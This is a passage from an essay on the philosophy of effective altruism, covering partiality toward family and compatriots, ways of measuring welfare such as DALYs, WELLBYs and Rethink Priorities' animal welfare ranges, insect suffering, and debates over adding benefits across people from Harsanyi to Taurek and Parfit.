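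These are correlations among volunteers' answers, and a lower score for concern about family is not evidence of neglect. The movement could attract people who feel less attached to their families, or its members could think they ought to give a lower answer. Belief in impartial beneficence also did not predict how much time or money the effective altruists said they gave, or which charities they chose when donating a real dollar.

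Even if partial motives produce more welfare, the utilitarian defence faces an objection about reasons. Suppose the cellist's daughter asks why her mother owes her special care. A utilitarian can answer that children do better on the whole when parents look after their own. But this makes the girl's claim a by-product of a good policy, and her mother would no longer have that reason to care for her if the policy stopped working. The utilitarian can reply that the mother needn't have this justification in mind, just as she needn't think about evolution when she hugs her daughter. But the utilitarian justification, unlike an evolutionary explanation of love, implies that she should love her daughter less if the facts change.

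The welfare justification for favouring one's own children also permits less than most parents want. A child needs attention, security and some money, and a society that discouraged parents from providing them would be miserable. It's much harder to argue that rich parents maximise welfare by spending a ten-thousandth dollar on their children.

### Mohists, Confucians and Christians

The followers of Mozi, a Chinese thinker of the fifth century BCE, blamed war and robbery on people who cared only for their own states and families. They taught *jian ai*, usually translated as "impartial care" or "inclusive care". In one of their arguments, a man leaving for battle must entrust his parents, wife and children to one of two friends. One friend cares for others' families as for his own, while the other cares only for his own. The Mohists thought that even an opponent of impartial care would choose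 the impartial friend.

The man would surely choose the impartial person, but the choice is set up unfairly, because most partial people will also feed a friend's children. He is also choosing out of love for his own family, so the argument gives him a reason to want other people to be impartial, which is weaker than a reason to be impartial himself.

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, replied that impartial care amounted to denying one's father. In his best-known example, which closely resembles Singer's pond, he said that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. He thought people learn to care within their families and then extend that care outwards to strangers, with less of it for those further away.

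In one exchange, a Mohist called Yi Zhi tries to combine the two views by saying that people should care for everyone equally but begin with their parents. This is close to the modern utilitarian position. Mencius asks whether Yi Zhi really believes that a man loves his neighbour's baby as much as his brother's, and accuses him of giving morality two roots, apparently because Yi Zhi takes the principle of equal care from doctrine and the motive from family love. The objection resembles the later complaint that utilitarians justify family love with the wrong reason.

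Christians have debated a similar question, which they call *ordo amoris*, the order of love. Augustine wrote that we should love everyone equally but can't help everyone, so we should help those whom place or circumstance brings closest, as if they had been chosen by lot. Thomas Aquinas thought we should also love those closer to us more. But he said we may help a stranger in extreme need before our own father if our father's need is less urgent.

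J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, revived the term in January 2025 while defending the administration's immigration policy. He described a Christian order in which people love their family first, then their neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and only after that prioritise the rest of the world. In a letter to the American bishops that February, Pope Francis wrote that Christian love is not a "concentric expansion of interests". He pointed to the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps a wounded man from another people.

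Vance can cite Aquinas for the idea that love has an order, but he left out Aquinas's exception for extreme need, which would cover many children at risk from malaria. The parable of the Good Samaritan, which Francis cites, doesn't settle whether donors should help distant strangers either, because the Samaritan helps a foreigner he comes across on the road.

### Compatriots

Compatriots are a harder case for partialists than families, because most compatriots never meet. Singer (2004) argues that a strong feeling that we owe them more is weak evidence that we do. Sidgwick recorded that his contemporaries thought they owed more kindness to their own countrymen and perhaps to their own race. Few philosophers now accept special duties based on race, however obvious these once seemed. Singer therefore tests special duties by asking whether one could justify them from an impartial standpoint.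 He thinks care within families passes this test much more easily than rich countries' preference for their own citizens.

A partialist will object that this test assumes equal reasons from the start. David Miller (2005) defends national partiality more directly. He argues that national communities are valuable in themselves and make democracy and social justice possible, and that special obligations help hold them together. But he also holds that a country may not violate foreigners' basic rights, even for a large benefit to its own people, and that it has some duty to help protect those rights abroad. Someone who accepts Miller's view could therefore still owe something to the child in Borno.

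National partiality may also apply only to some goods. Jeremy Davis argues in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* that certain relationships give people reasons to favour each other only in particular contexts. A colleague may have a stronger claim than a stranger to your help with a grant application, but not to your kidney. If citizenship is similar, Americans might have a special claim on one another for schools and pensions but not for private donations.

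In *Do Obligations to Co-nationals Constrain Effective Altruism?*, Ryan Davis (2025) argues that membership cannot create an obligation to put fellow members before strangers unless the member has voluntarily accepted it. His example is a supermarket chain that has prospered in a city struck by a hurricane. The company must decide whether to help there or give where the money would do more good. Many business ethicists think the chain's ties to the city create a duty that comes before any reason to help strangers, but on Davis's view those ties alone create no such duty.

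Davis's argument depends on the difference between a reason and an obligation. If you promised to meet someone for lunch, he can demand to know where you are. If you merely see him eating alone, you may have a good reason to join him, but he can't demand it. Davis applies this test to the examples that defenders of unchosen duties use. A woman whose friend misses the last bus may feel that she must fetch him, while the friend feels that he has no right to insist. Her feeling therefore doesn't prove an obligation. A country's influence on someone's character doesn't prove one either, and neither does her identifying with the country, which happens in her own mind and gives her compatriots no standing to make demands.

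The bus stop is a good example, but Davis relies too heavily on what the person in need may demand. By his own account, other members of the moral community can also hold people to their obligations. A brother may rightly insist that his sister share the work of caring for their father, even if the father would never ask and neither sibling chose him. Davis is more persuasive about compatriots. People stranded by a hurricane demand rescue, but mainly from officials who have taken on that job. They seem to have much less standing to demand that a shopkeeper in another state redirect her malaria-net donation to them.

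If Davis is right, national ties can justify giving at home but can't make it wrong to give abroad. He doesn't conclude that anyone must give abroad, and in *The Strength and Scope of Duty* (2024) he sketches the view that people have no unchosen obligation to contribute to aid at all.

Partiality also faces an objection on behalf of outsiders, which Lange explains with a society of three people. When A and B form a special relationship, each gains an extra claim on the other, while C, who has done nothing, gains none. This hardly matters if all three are comfortable. But if A and B are rich and C is poor, partiality adds to their existing advantage, as it does when citizens of rich countries favour their compatriots.

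### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

A cruder form of the dispute reached American politics in mid-September 2026, when the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (background in Scribner (2026), *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The following week, a memo circulated in the White House accusing the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House.

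The administration's main quarrel with effective altruism was about AI. Officials argued that safety advocates with ties to the movement would make the United States fall behind China. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the attacks as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before that worry led to legislation.

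Still, many people sincerely hold the objection in the memo. It is wrong about what effective altruists value, since they give foreigners equal weight, not extra weight, and the part about shrimp depends on how much animals' welfare counts. It is more accurate about where the money goes. A donor who weighs everyone equally will send most of her money abroad, because $4,000 can save a life in Borno and almost never can in Ohio. The forum post *Cosmopolitanism* notes that no wing of the movement works exclusively on poverty in the United States.

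Singer replied on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), which Suzi Jamil published in his newsletter. He pointed to $1.4 billion for charities that GiveWell expects to save over 340,000 lives, and to the deaths that followed the administration's aid cuts. He also wrote that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. He linked to an article in *The Economist* of 1 October 2026, but gave no percentage, sample size or pollster's name.

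Such a majority could consist of very few people. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, 12 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent really had. An earlier analysis, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, disputed a YouGov figure of 22 per cent in the same way. In a previous survey of 6,130 people, 19 per cent claimed to know the term, but only 2.6 per cent passed the strictest checks. The attacks have probably made the movement better known since then. In any case, someone who believes that Americans should come first could accept all of Singer's figures without changing her mind, because he defends the movement's results and doesn't argue against partiality.

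### Partiality with money set aside for giving

MacAskill's definition allows most family spending, since it covers only resources that people have put aside for doing good. The cellist can pay for her daughter's teeth from one budget and give impartially from another. The remaining conflict is over the giving budget. Effective altruists are cause-neutral, which means they choose which problems to spend it on only by how much good they can do.

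In *Doing Good Better* (2015), MacAskill describes visiting a hospital in Ethiopia that treats women with obstetric fistula, a severe childbirth injury. Though moved, he decided not to give to the hospital's supporters, since he would have been favouring these women over others merely because he had happened to meet them. *Solidarity Over Charity*, by contrast, defends mutual aid and denies that giving to people or causes one cares about is wrong "or even less than ideal".

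That denial seems too strong for most charitable gifts. Suppose the cellist's father died in a hospice, and she wants to support it. Its future patients are strangers to her, like the children in Borno, so she has no relationship with them that could justify preferring them. Her tie is to her father, and her wish to honour him may be a good reason to give. But it makes the gift more like paying for his headstone, which she would hardly count as part of her effort to help strangers.

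People who allocate other donors' money have even less justification for acting on preferences like hers. A GiveWell researcher whose mother died of breast cancer is in much the same position as the professor on the hiring committee. Donors have trusted the researcher to find the most cost-effective charities, and her loss is no reason to rank a cancer charity higher.

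## What counts as welfare, and whose welfare counts

The GiveWell researcher who sets her own loss aside still needs a standard for ranking charities. MacAskill provisionally proposes welfare, but philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and evaluators disagree about how to quantify welfare.

### Pleasure, desire and the objective list

Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse for the person living it. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she enjoys it. Objective-list theorists think that some things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Derek Parfit set out this division in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and most philosophers still use it.

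Suppose a volunteer can spend one afternoon a week with Ivor. She could watch old comedies with him, which he would enjoy most. She could help him sort 30,000 bus tickets by serial number, which he wants more than anything, though it makes him tense and cross. Or she could teach him to read, which he has no wish to learn. A hedonist would choose the comedies and a desire theorist the tickets, while an objective-list theorist might well choose the reading lessons.

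All three theories have awkward implications. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they care about more than experience. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a train, hoping she recovers, and never hearing of her again. If she recovers, your desire is satisfied, but your life hardly seems to have gone better. Some desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life, or only desires one would have if well informed. A well-informed Ivor might want to read after all. Objective-list theorists have to explain how reading can be good for Ivor if he doesn't enjoy it or care about it.

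Donors to malaria charities can mostly ignore the dispute over whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or goods such as friendship, because a child who dies at two loses all three. The dispute matters more for programmes that treat depression or relieve poverty, and even more for animals.

### Making welfare countable

Health economists count disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life, through early death or through illness:

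$$\text{DALYs} = (\text{deaths} \times \text{years lost per death}) + (\text{cases} \times \text{disability weight} \times \text{years of illness})$$

The disability weight in a disability-adjusted life year (DALY) runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers have estimated the weights largely by asking people which of two described patients is healthier. DALYs therefore measure health and leave out poverty or loneliness that doesn't make anyone ill.

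Life-satisfaction years, or WELLBYs, cover more than health. One WELLBY is one point on a 0-to-10 life-satisfaction scale for one person for one year. To compare saving lives with improving them, an evaluator must also choose a neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone.

Suppose two programmes cost the same. The first saves two children, who each live another 60 healthy years at a satisfaction of 4.5. The second treats 400 people for depression. For one year, the treatment lowers each person's disability weight by 0.25 and raises their satisfaction by one point.

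| Measure | Saving two children | Treating 400 people |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs averted | 2 × 60 = **120** | 400 × 0.25 = 100 |
| WELLBYs, neutral point 2 | 120 × 2.5 = 300 | 400 × 1 = **400** |
| WELLBYs, neutral point 0 | 120 × 4.5 = **540** | 400 × 1 = 400 |

These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. Switching from DALYs to WELLBYs reverses the ranking, and moving the neutral point reverses it again, even though nothing has changed for any of the 402 people.

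GiveWell uses a third method, which it calls moral weights. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, an IDinsight report for GiveWell, gives examples of the comparisons involved, such as saving a child under five against preventing a case of severe anaemia or raising a poor family's consumption for a year. For several years GiveWell valued a young child's life at a little over 100 times a doubling of one person's consumption for a year, relying partly on surveys of its donors and of poor households in Ghana and Kenya. If a life is worth 100 doublings, a cash programme that doubles consumption for 250 people for a year does more good than the programme that saves two children, which is worth 200 doublings. If a life is worth 150, saving the two children is worth 300 doublings and does more good than the cash programme.

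IDinsight's researchers argue that anyone who allocates limited money must make such judgements, because every budget implies some trade-off. They are right, but this gives no reason to prefer 100 to 150. It is, however, a good reason for evaluators to publish their weights, so that donors who disagree can redo the calculation.

### What welfarism leaves out

W. D. Ross compared two worlds in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Both contain the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain, but in the first the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. MacAskill's pairing test ranks the worlds equally, because both contain the same levels of welfare. Ross thought the first was plainly better, and most people would agree with him.

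Fairness can also matter when nobody deserves more than anyone else. If two patients need the only available kidney, a doctor can toss a coin or give it to the one she met first. Either way, one patient lives and the other dies. Someone who values fairness for its own sake thinks the coin toss improves the outcome, but a welfarist can favour it only for its effects on welfare, such as avoiding resentment.

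Other philosophers think some things have value even when they contribute to no one's welfare. Richard Routley (1973) imagined the last person on Earth destroying every living thing before he died, and thought this would be wrong even though no human being would lose by it. Works of art and knowledge of no practical use may also have value apart from welfare. An objective-list theorist can count some of these goods as welfare, since knowing the age of the universe may be good for the person who knows it. But this approach can't explain any value that a species of moss might have if nobody ever sees it.

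MacAskill's working assumption is that helping people is so cheap that welfare can stand in for the good as a whole. This is easy to defend in some cases. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, donors gave about €846 million to restore it. If health programmes had been able to spend all that money at $4,000 per life saved, it could have saved over 200,000 children. Even someone who values the cathedral for its own sake can think that saving those children matters more.

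The assumption is weaker for biodiversity. Some species are cheap to protect, and a donor who thinks the extinction of a frog is very bad in itself might conclude that $4,000 does more good protecting a swamp than funding a clinic. MacAskill has shown that helping people is cheap, but not that it is cheaper than protecting other goods. A donor can pursue a non-welfarist project alongside effective altruism, as MacAskill and Pummer suggest, but she then has to decide how to divide her money between the two, and effective altruism is supposed to help with that kind of decision.

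Effective altruism could drop welfarism and keep its definition. Evaluators could set a moral weight for a species of frog, much as GiveWell sets one for a child's life. They would need to rebuild most of their tools, though, since DALYs and WELLBYs don't count the extinction of a species. Their recommendations might also change a good deal. A conservationist considers a rainforest precious, while a welfarist values it only for what its inhabitants feel. Most of the animals in it are insects, and many die soon after hatching, so if insects can suffer, a welfarist might think the forest does more harm than good.

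### Equal consideration and welfare ranges

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argued for equal consideration of interests, which means giving similar interests the same weight regardless of species. A slap that hurts a baby may hardly bother a horse. But if a harder blow hurts the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, Singer thinks it is just as bad, other things being equal. His principle does not require equal treatment, since a pig, for example, has no interest in voting. It is also consistent with his view that killing a person is usually worse than killing a mouse, because people have plans for their future.

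His main argument is against discounting animals' pain. Anyone who discounts it because animals can't talk or reason would have to discount the pain of babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities just as much. He thinks discounting it only because animals belong to another species resembles discounting someone's pain because of her race.

Even if Singer is right, a donor still needs to know whether a hen can suffer as intensely as a person. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* points out that Rethink Priorities set out to answer this question. Its project ran from 2021 to 2023 and used "moral weight" in a different sense from GiveWell. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, describes the project's sense roughly as the adjustment that makes the effects of an animal programme comparable with those of other programmes.

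Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* assumes that hedonism is true and that equal amounts of welfare count equally. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in, as a fraction of the human range. Since nobody can directly measure how intense a hen's pain is, the researchers searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for about 100 traits that might be related to intensity, such as parental care or the ability to unlearn a habit that is no longer rewarded.

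Duffy describes the next steps in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. She ran 10,000 simulations for each species. If reviewers had judged that an animal "likely" had a trait, she assigned that trait a probability of 75 to 100 per cent, and she treated unknown traits as absent. She then divided the animal's score by a human's, adjusted the result for the possibility that some animals experience time faster, and multiplied it by the probability that the animal is sentient, meaning able to feel anything at all.

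| Animal | Probability of sentience (median) | Welfare range (median) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.97 | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.90 | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.33 | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Shrimp | 0.31, borrowed from crabs | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.22 | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

*Weighing Animal Welfare*, a book from the project that Oxford University Press later published, gives a mean of 0.27 for shrimp, up from Duffy's mean of 0.19. The earlier figure of 0.031 was a median. When an estimate is this uncertain, a few simulations with high values raise the mean far above the median. The mean for black soldier flies rose from 0.044 to 0.073.

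These figures compare how intensely animals can feel at a given moment. They don't imply that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer than chickens. Rethink Priorities shows how to use the figures with the example of hens moved from cages to cage-free barns. Suppose caged hens are half as badly off as they could be, and cage-free hens a quarter as badly off. At the median welfare range, the move averts 0.332 × 0.25, or 0.083, DALYs per hen each year. Saving a child who will live another 60 healthy years is then worth as much as moving about 720 hens for a year. The number of hens falls to about 280 at the 95th percentile and rises to about 120,000 at the 5th.

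A deeper weakness than these wide ranges is that the evidence about hens and shrimp doesn't show which formula for turning traits into scores reflects how much they can suffer. In the simplest models, an animal with a tenth of the traits gets a tenth of the human score. Another model cubes the scores, so the same animal gets a thousandth. Rethink Priorities calls its numbers placeholders and recognises that its traits are crude. But donors who reject the numbers still need some figure, and ignoring hens means giving them a weight of zero.

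### When small animals outnumber everyone

About $10^{18}$ insects are alive at any time, according to *Thinking insect suffering is the biggest deal in the world*. Suppose each has the silkworm's median welfare range, the lowest in the table, which already allows for a 96 per cent chance that silkworms feel nothing:

$$10^{18} \times 0.002 = 2 \times 10^{15}$$

There are about 8.3 billion people, so insects' combined capacity for welfare would be about 240,000 times humanity's. If that estimate is a thousand times too high, insects' total would still be 240 times humanity's. Humanity's total would match or exceed it only if each insect counted for no more than about one 120-millionth of a person. Jeff Sebo named the problem in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), a pun on Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" about enormous populations.

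*Insects are not moderately important* argues that insect suffering must be either the most important thing in the world or of no importance, because it would be a strange coincidence if each insect's moral weight were just small enough to offset the number of insects. This follows if the total is the number of insects times the weight of each. *Why I am not utilitarian* (2021) rejects that kind of sum. It argues that an insect's worst sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling", and that no number of these could outweigh one person's near-worst suffering. The question of whether tiny harms add up in this way also applies to people.

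The argument reached a much larger audience in mid-September 2026, when Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy student who writes the blog *Bentham's Bulldog*, published "Insects Matter More Than People". After the post drew widespread scorn, he added a note on 20 September saying that he spoke only for himself and held "a minority view" among utilitarians, effective altruists and analytic philosophers.

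Some critics disputed the biology. Adelstein had put the odds that insects feel pain at over 50 per cent, and Beijer (2026), in *On insect death and the crisis of post-literacy*, objected that pain in mammals depends heavily on the cerebral cortex, which insects lack. He also rightly noted that reacting to damage is different from feeling it. His point about the cortex proves less, because octopuses lack one too, and British law has recognised them as sentient since 2022. Veit (2026) reports in *Breaking News* that in November 126 academics and professionals asked the British government to set up a process for reviewing evidence about other groups of animals. Adelstein's odds are higher than Duffy's median for any insect she studied, but cutting them from 50 per cent to 5 would reduce the total only tenfold.

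The economist Noah Smith (2026) says in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* that economists learn from the start a kind of utilitarianism which holds that people ought to get what they want. This supports some attractive policies, such as taking a billion dollars from Elon Musk, who would not notice the loss, and giving $100,000 each to 10,000 working-class people, who would notice the gain. But the same reasoning leads by small steps to the question of whether bugs matter more than people, "and everyone just starts laughing at you". Smith thinks the insect question exposes fundamental flaws in utilitarianism, and that people avoid these flaws in practice by applying the theory selectively.

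Smith's economists count what people want, whereas Rethink Priorities counts pleasure and pain. A desire theorist might give insects less weight, since they seem to want very little. But Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism would lower its animal figures by only about two-thirds, which hardly matters when the insect total is 240,000 times the human one. The argument doesn't require all of utilitarianism either, since a deontologist who would never kill one person to save five could accept every step of the multiplication. Adelstein, in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, says that he is a utilitarian but that his arguments don't depend on it. He is right that anyone can object to insects' suffering, but the claim that insects matter more than people requires the stronger assumption that small amounts of welfare add up without limit.

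In *Bugs*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) uses insects to argue against animal rights in general. Even strict vegans kill bugs by walking and living in houses, and he has never heard one condemn this. He infers that they don't really believe killing bugs is wrong, and that it therefore probably isn't. Jain monks are a counterexample, since they sweep the ground before them to avoid crushing insects. People's habits are also poor evidence about morality, since many slaveholders admitted that slavery was wrong but kept their slaves.

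*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) raises the dilemma for three recent books whose principles seem to give animals or future AI systems priority over people, but whose proposals are fairly conservative. Perhaps the books should endorse the radical conclusion, or perhaps readers should reject the principles.

### Defences of human priority

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to one's species in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He denied that the universe has any point of view from which humans could matter more or less than other creatures, so people can favour humans without claiming that humans are important to the universe. Williams imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" was the question to ask anyone who considered helping the aliens.

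Racists can ask the same question. Williams replied that they rarely treat "he's white" as a reason in itself and usually invent others, such as claims about intelligence, whereas "she's a human being" works as a reason on its own. This is doubtful, since plenty of people have helped members of their own race or tribe simply because they belonged to it. Like other defences of partiality, his view also doesn't specify how strongly we may favour our own side, though he did not think it permitted cruelty to animals.

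Shelly Kagan bases human priority on mental capacities instead. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), he argues that a person's more complex mind gives her a higher moral status than a mouse has, so the same amount of pain matters more when she feels it. To protect people with severe cognitive disabilities, he gives some extra status to beings who could have been persons, even if they never will be. Rethink Priorities considers such hierarchies very hard to defend. One difficulty is that beings with far more complex minds than ours would outrank us, and few people would accept that their own pain mattered less as a result.

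Kagan's view could change how a donor compares hens with children, but it cannot by itself keep insects from outweighing humans in the total. If an insect's pain counted for a thousandth as much as equal pain in a person, the insects' total would still be 240 times humanity's.

Views that ground dignity in personhood can hold that no number of insects matters as much as one person. Kant distinguished things that have a price, which something else can replace, from persons, who have a dignity that nothing can replace. He thought persons had this dignity because they could govern themselves by reason. Singer's challenge about babies applies to this view too, and Kantians usually answer that babies will become rational or belong to a rational kind. Some Kantians, including Christine Korsgaard in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), argue that Kantians should treat animals as ends in themselves too.

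A ban on sacrificing people for other gains does not settle how a donor should divide her money. Paying for better conditions for hens sacrifices no one's dignity, even if the money would otherwise have gone to a malaria charity. To rule it out, she would have to believe that any benefit to a person comes before every benefit to animals, so that curing one man's hiccups would come before freeing a billion hens from cages. The view that people's serious needs come first is far more plausible, and it allows her to put farm animals ahead of lesser human needs.

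A donor who accepts that insect welfare is a very large problem need not give all her money to it, because a problem's size doesn't determine how much another dollar would help. According to *Caring about bugs isn't weird*, groups working on invertebrates probably couldn't yet absorb $25 million to $30 million, about a tenth of what the whole animal movement spends, and well-meant attempts to help could easily do harm.

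## Adding up benefits across different people

Donors add up welfare across people whenever they weigh large benefits for a few people against small benefits for many. The early utilitarians did this too, but hardly defended it. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each individual and "take the balance", without explaining why adding was the right method. The economist John Harsanyi supplied a proof in 1955, which is still the best argument for adding.

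### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. It has three premises:

1. How good prospects are for each person obeys expected utility theory.
2. How good prospects are overall also obeys expected utility theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

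Expected utility theory holds that we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that we find the value of a prospect by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), a coconut is the worst outcome for both Ann and Bob, with a utility of 0, and a banana is the best, with a utility of 1. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, it has a utility of 0.6 for her. In the same example, a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob.

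Now toss a coin to decide who gets what:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Lottery 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has a 50 per cent chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has a 50 per cent chance of a strawberry in both. By premise 3, the lotteries are equally good. By premise 2, the value of each lottery is the average of the values of its two outcomes. If we set the value of two coconuts at 0, the halves cancel and leave

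$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = V(\text{apple, coconut}) + V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

The value of helping both people is therefore the value of helping Ann plus the value of helping Bob, although none of the premises mentioned adding people's benefits together. When only Ann's fruit varies, premise 3 makes the overall ranking follow hers, so the first term on the right is 0.6 times some weight. The second is 0.8 times another weight. With more people, the total becomes

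$$V = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

So far, Ann's welfare could count a hundred times as much as Bob's. Impartiality rules this out, because if swapping two people's levels of welfare never makes an outcome better or worse, everyone's welfare must count on the same scale with the same weight.

Critics have attacked different premises. Peter Diamond (1967) rejected the second premise on grounds of fairness. If two patients need the only available kidney and giving it to either would be equally good, the premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than choosing one of them.

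Egalitarians tend to reject the third premise. In lottery 1 Ann and Bob do about equally well however the coin lands, while in lottery 2 one of them always does much worse than the other. Someone who cares about equality may therefore prefer lottery 1, even though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, mentions another ground for rejecting this premise. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people's views of their own prospects depend partly on factual beliefs, and that these beliefs deserve less deference than people's tastes.

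Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a different criticism, which applies even if all the premises are true. The theorem adds up utilities, which may not be amounts of welfare. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her welfare. Two people with 5 units of welfare each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of 3.16. The theorem allows the equal outcome to rank higher for this reason, which is a prioritarian view, whereas a utilitarian would consider the two outcomes equally good. However, the theorem does require attitudes to inequality to match attitudes to risk. Anyone who uses square roots must also think that 5 units for certain are better for a person than an even chance of 10 or nothing.

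Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "welfare" had no precise scale before decision theorists offered one. People could tell which of two lives was better, but there were several ways to define how much better, and gambles provide a sensible one. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". That may be too dismissive, since most people would say, without thinking about gambles, that depression reduces someone's welfare more than hay fever does. But the dispute makes little difference to whether enough small benefits can outweigh a large one. With or without the square root, enough people's headaches will outweigh one death, as long as each headache counts for something.

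### Infinitely many people

Harsanyi assumed a finite population. Cosmologists have evidence that the universe may be infinite, in which case it probably contains infinitely many people. In *Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that theories which add up everyone's good would then seem to imply that nothing we do matters. The totals of happiness and misery would be infinite whatever we did, so preventing a holocaust would be no better than causing one.

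In *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (*Noûs*, 2026), Jacob Nebel finds a problem in Harsanyi's approach itself. He argues that anyone who is rational and wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others.

Equal weights cause trouble when the population is infinite. A 1-in-1,000 chance of giving everyone one unit of welfare is better than the same chance of giving one unit to only 2,000 people, which is worth as much as two certain units. It is therefore better than giving one person one unit for certain. The same reasoning applies to a 1-in-a-trillion chance, which we can compare with the same chance of helping two trillion people, and to any smaller chance. But expected utility theory does not allow a prize so good that every chance of it, however tiny, is better than a certain benefit. To avoid this, the weights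 given to different people have to shrink, for example from a half to a quarter to an eighth, so that their total stays finite. Some people's welfare then has to count for more than others'.

Nebel concludes that, on this individualistic approach, value must be fundamentally agent-relative, so that people need not share a single common aim. Partialists might welcome this conclusion, although the argument doesn't show that a person should put her family first. An impartialist could instead give up part of expected utility theory for infinite cases. Ordinary comparisons between charities seem largely unaffected, because a donor who affects only finitely many people can add up the differences she makes and ignore everyone else.

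### Separate persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. He thought they treated society as if it were one person, with some members' gains making up for other members' losses. A woman may sensibly endure a painful operation for the sake of many healthy years, but if a stranger gets those years, she bears the pain without the benefit. The objection therefore applies to small groups as well as to whole societies.

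He was right that a gain to one person does not compensate another. But this doesn't show that adding is wrong, because nearly every way of sharing scarce help leaves someone with an uncompensated loss. If a hospital has one dose of a drug and gives it to the sickest patient, the others get nothing in return. Harsanyi's third premise also considers how Ann and Bob each fare separately, so he did not treat them as one person.

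John Taurek went much further in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (Lawlor 2006) sets out his main case, in which David needs all of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to choose between David and the five. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit 1978) goes through Taurek's arguments one at a time.

Taurek argues that because David may take the drug to save himself, a bystander may also use it to save David. Parfit replies that David may save himself only because his own life is at stake, and the bystander's is not. If the permission extended to bystanders, then because a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, a bystander could also save the man's arm and let the stranger die.

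Taurek also denied that suffering adds up across people, since fifty people's headaches never give anyone a migraine. Parfit agrees that nobody feels the sum, but argues that fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache does, and that spreading them across fifty people doesn't reduce the total. If suffering adds up only when one person feels it all, he argues, we could just as well require that she feel it all at one time, and then years of pain would be no worse than their worst moment.

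Finally, Taurek thought that saving the five failed to show equal concern for David. Parfit answers, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." This doesn't quite refute Taurek, since tossing a coin also treats all six people alike. Scanlon has a stronger reply. If the drug could save either David or one other person, a coin toss seems fair. But if the drug could save four more people alongside that other person and the rescuer still tosses a coin, each of the four can complain that the rescuer is acting exactly as he would if they were not there. Critics including Michael Otsuka doubt that this argument avoids combining people's claims, but it doesn't require anyone to believe in a sum of suffering.

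### Headaches and the World Cup

Most critics are much less concerned with counting people than with what is being counted. In an example from MacAskill and Pummer, preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of welfare and preventing a death is worth 1,000. Preventing 200,001 headaches is then worth 2,000.01 units, slightly more than saving two lives. Many people doubt that preventing headaches, however many, could be worth even one life.

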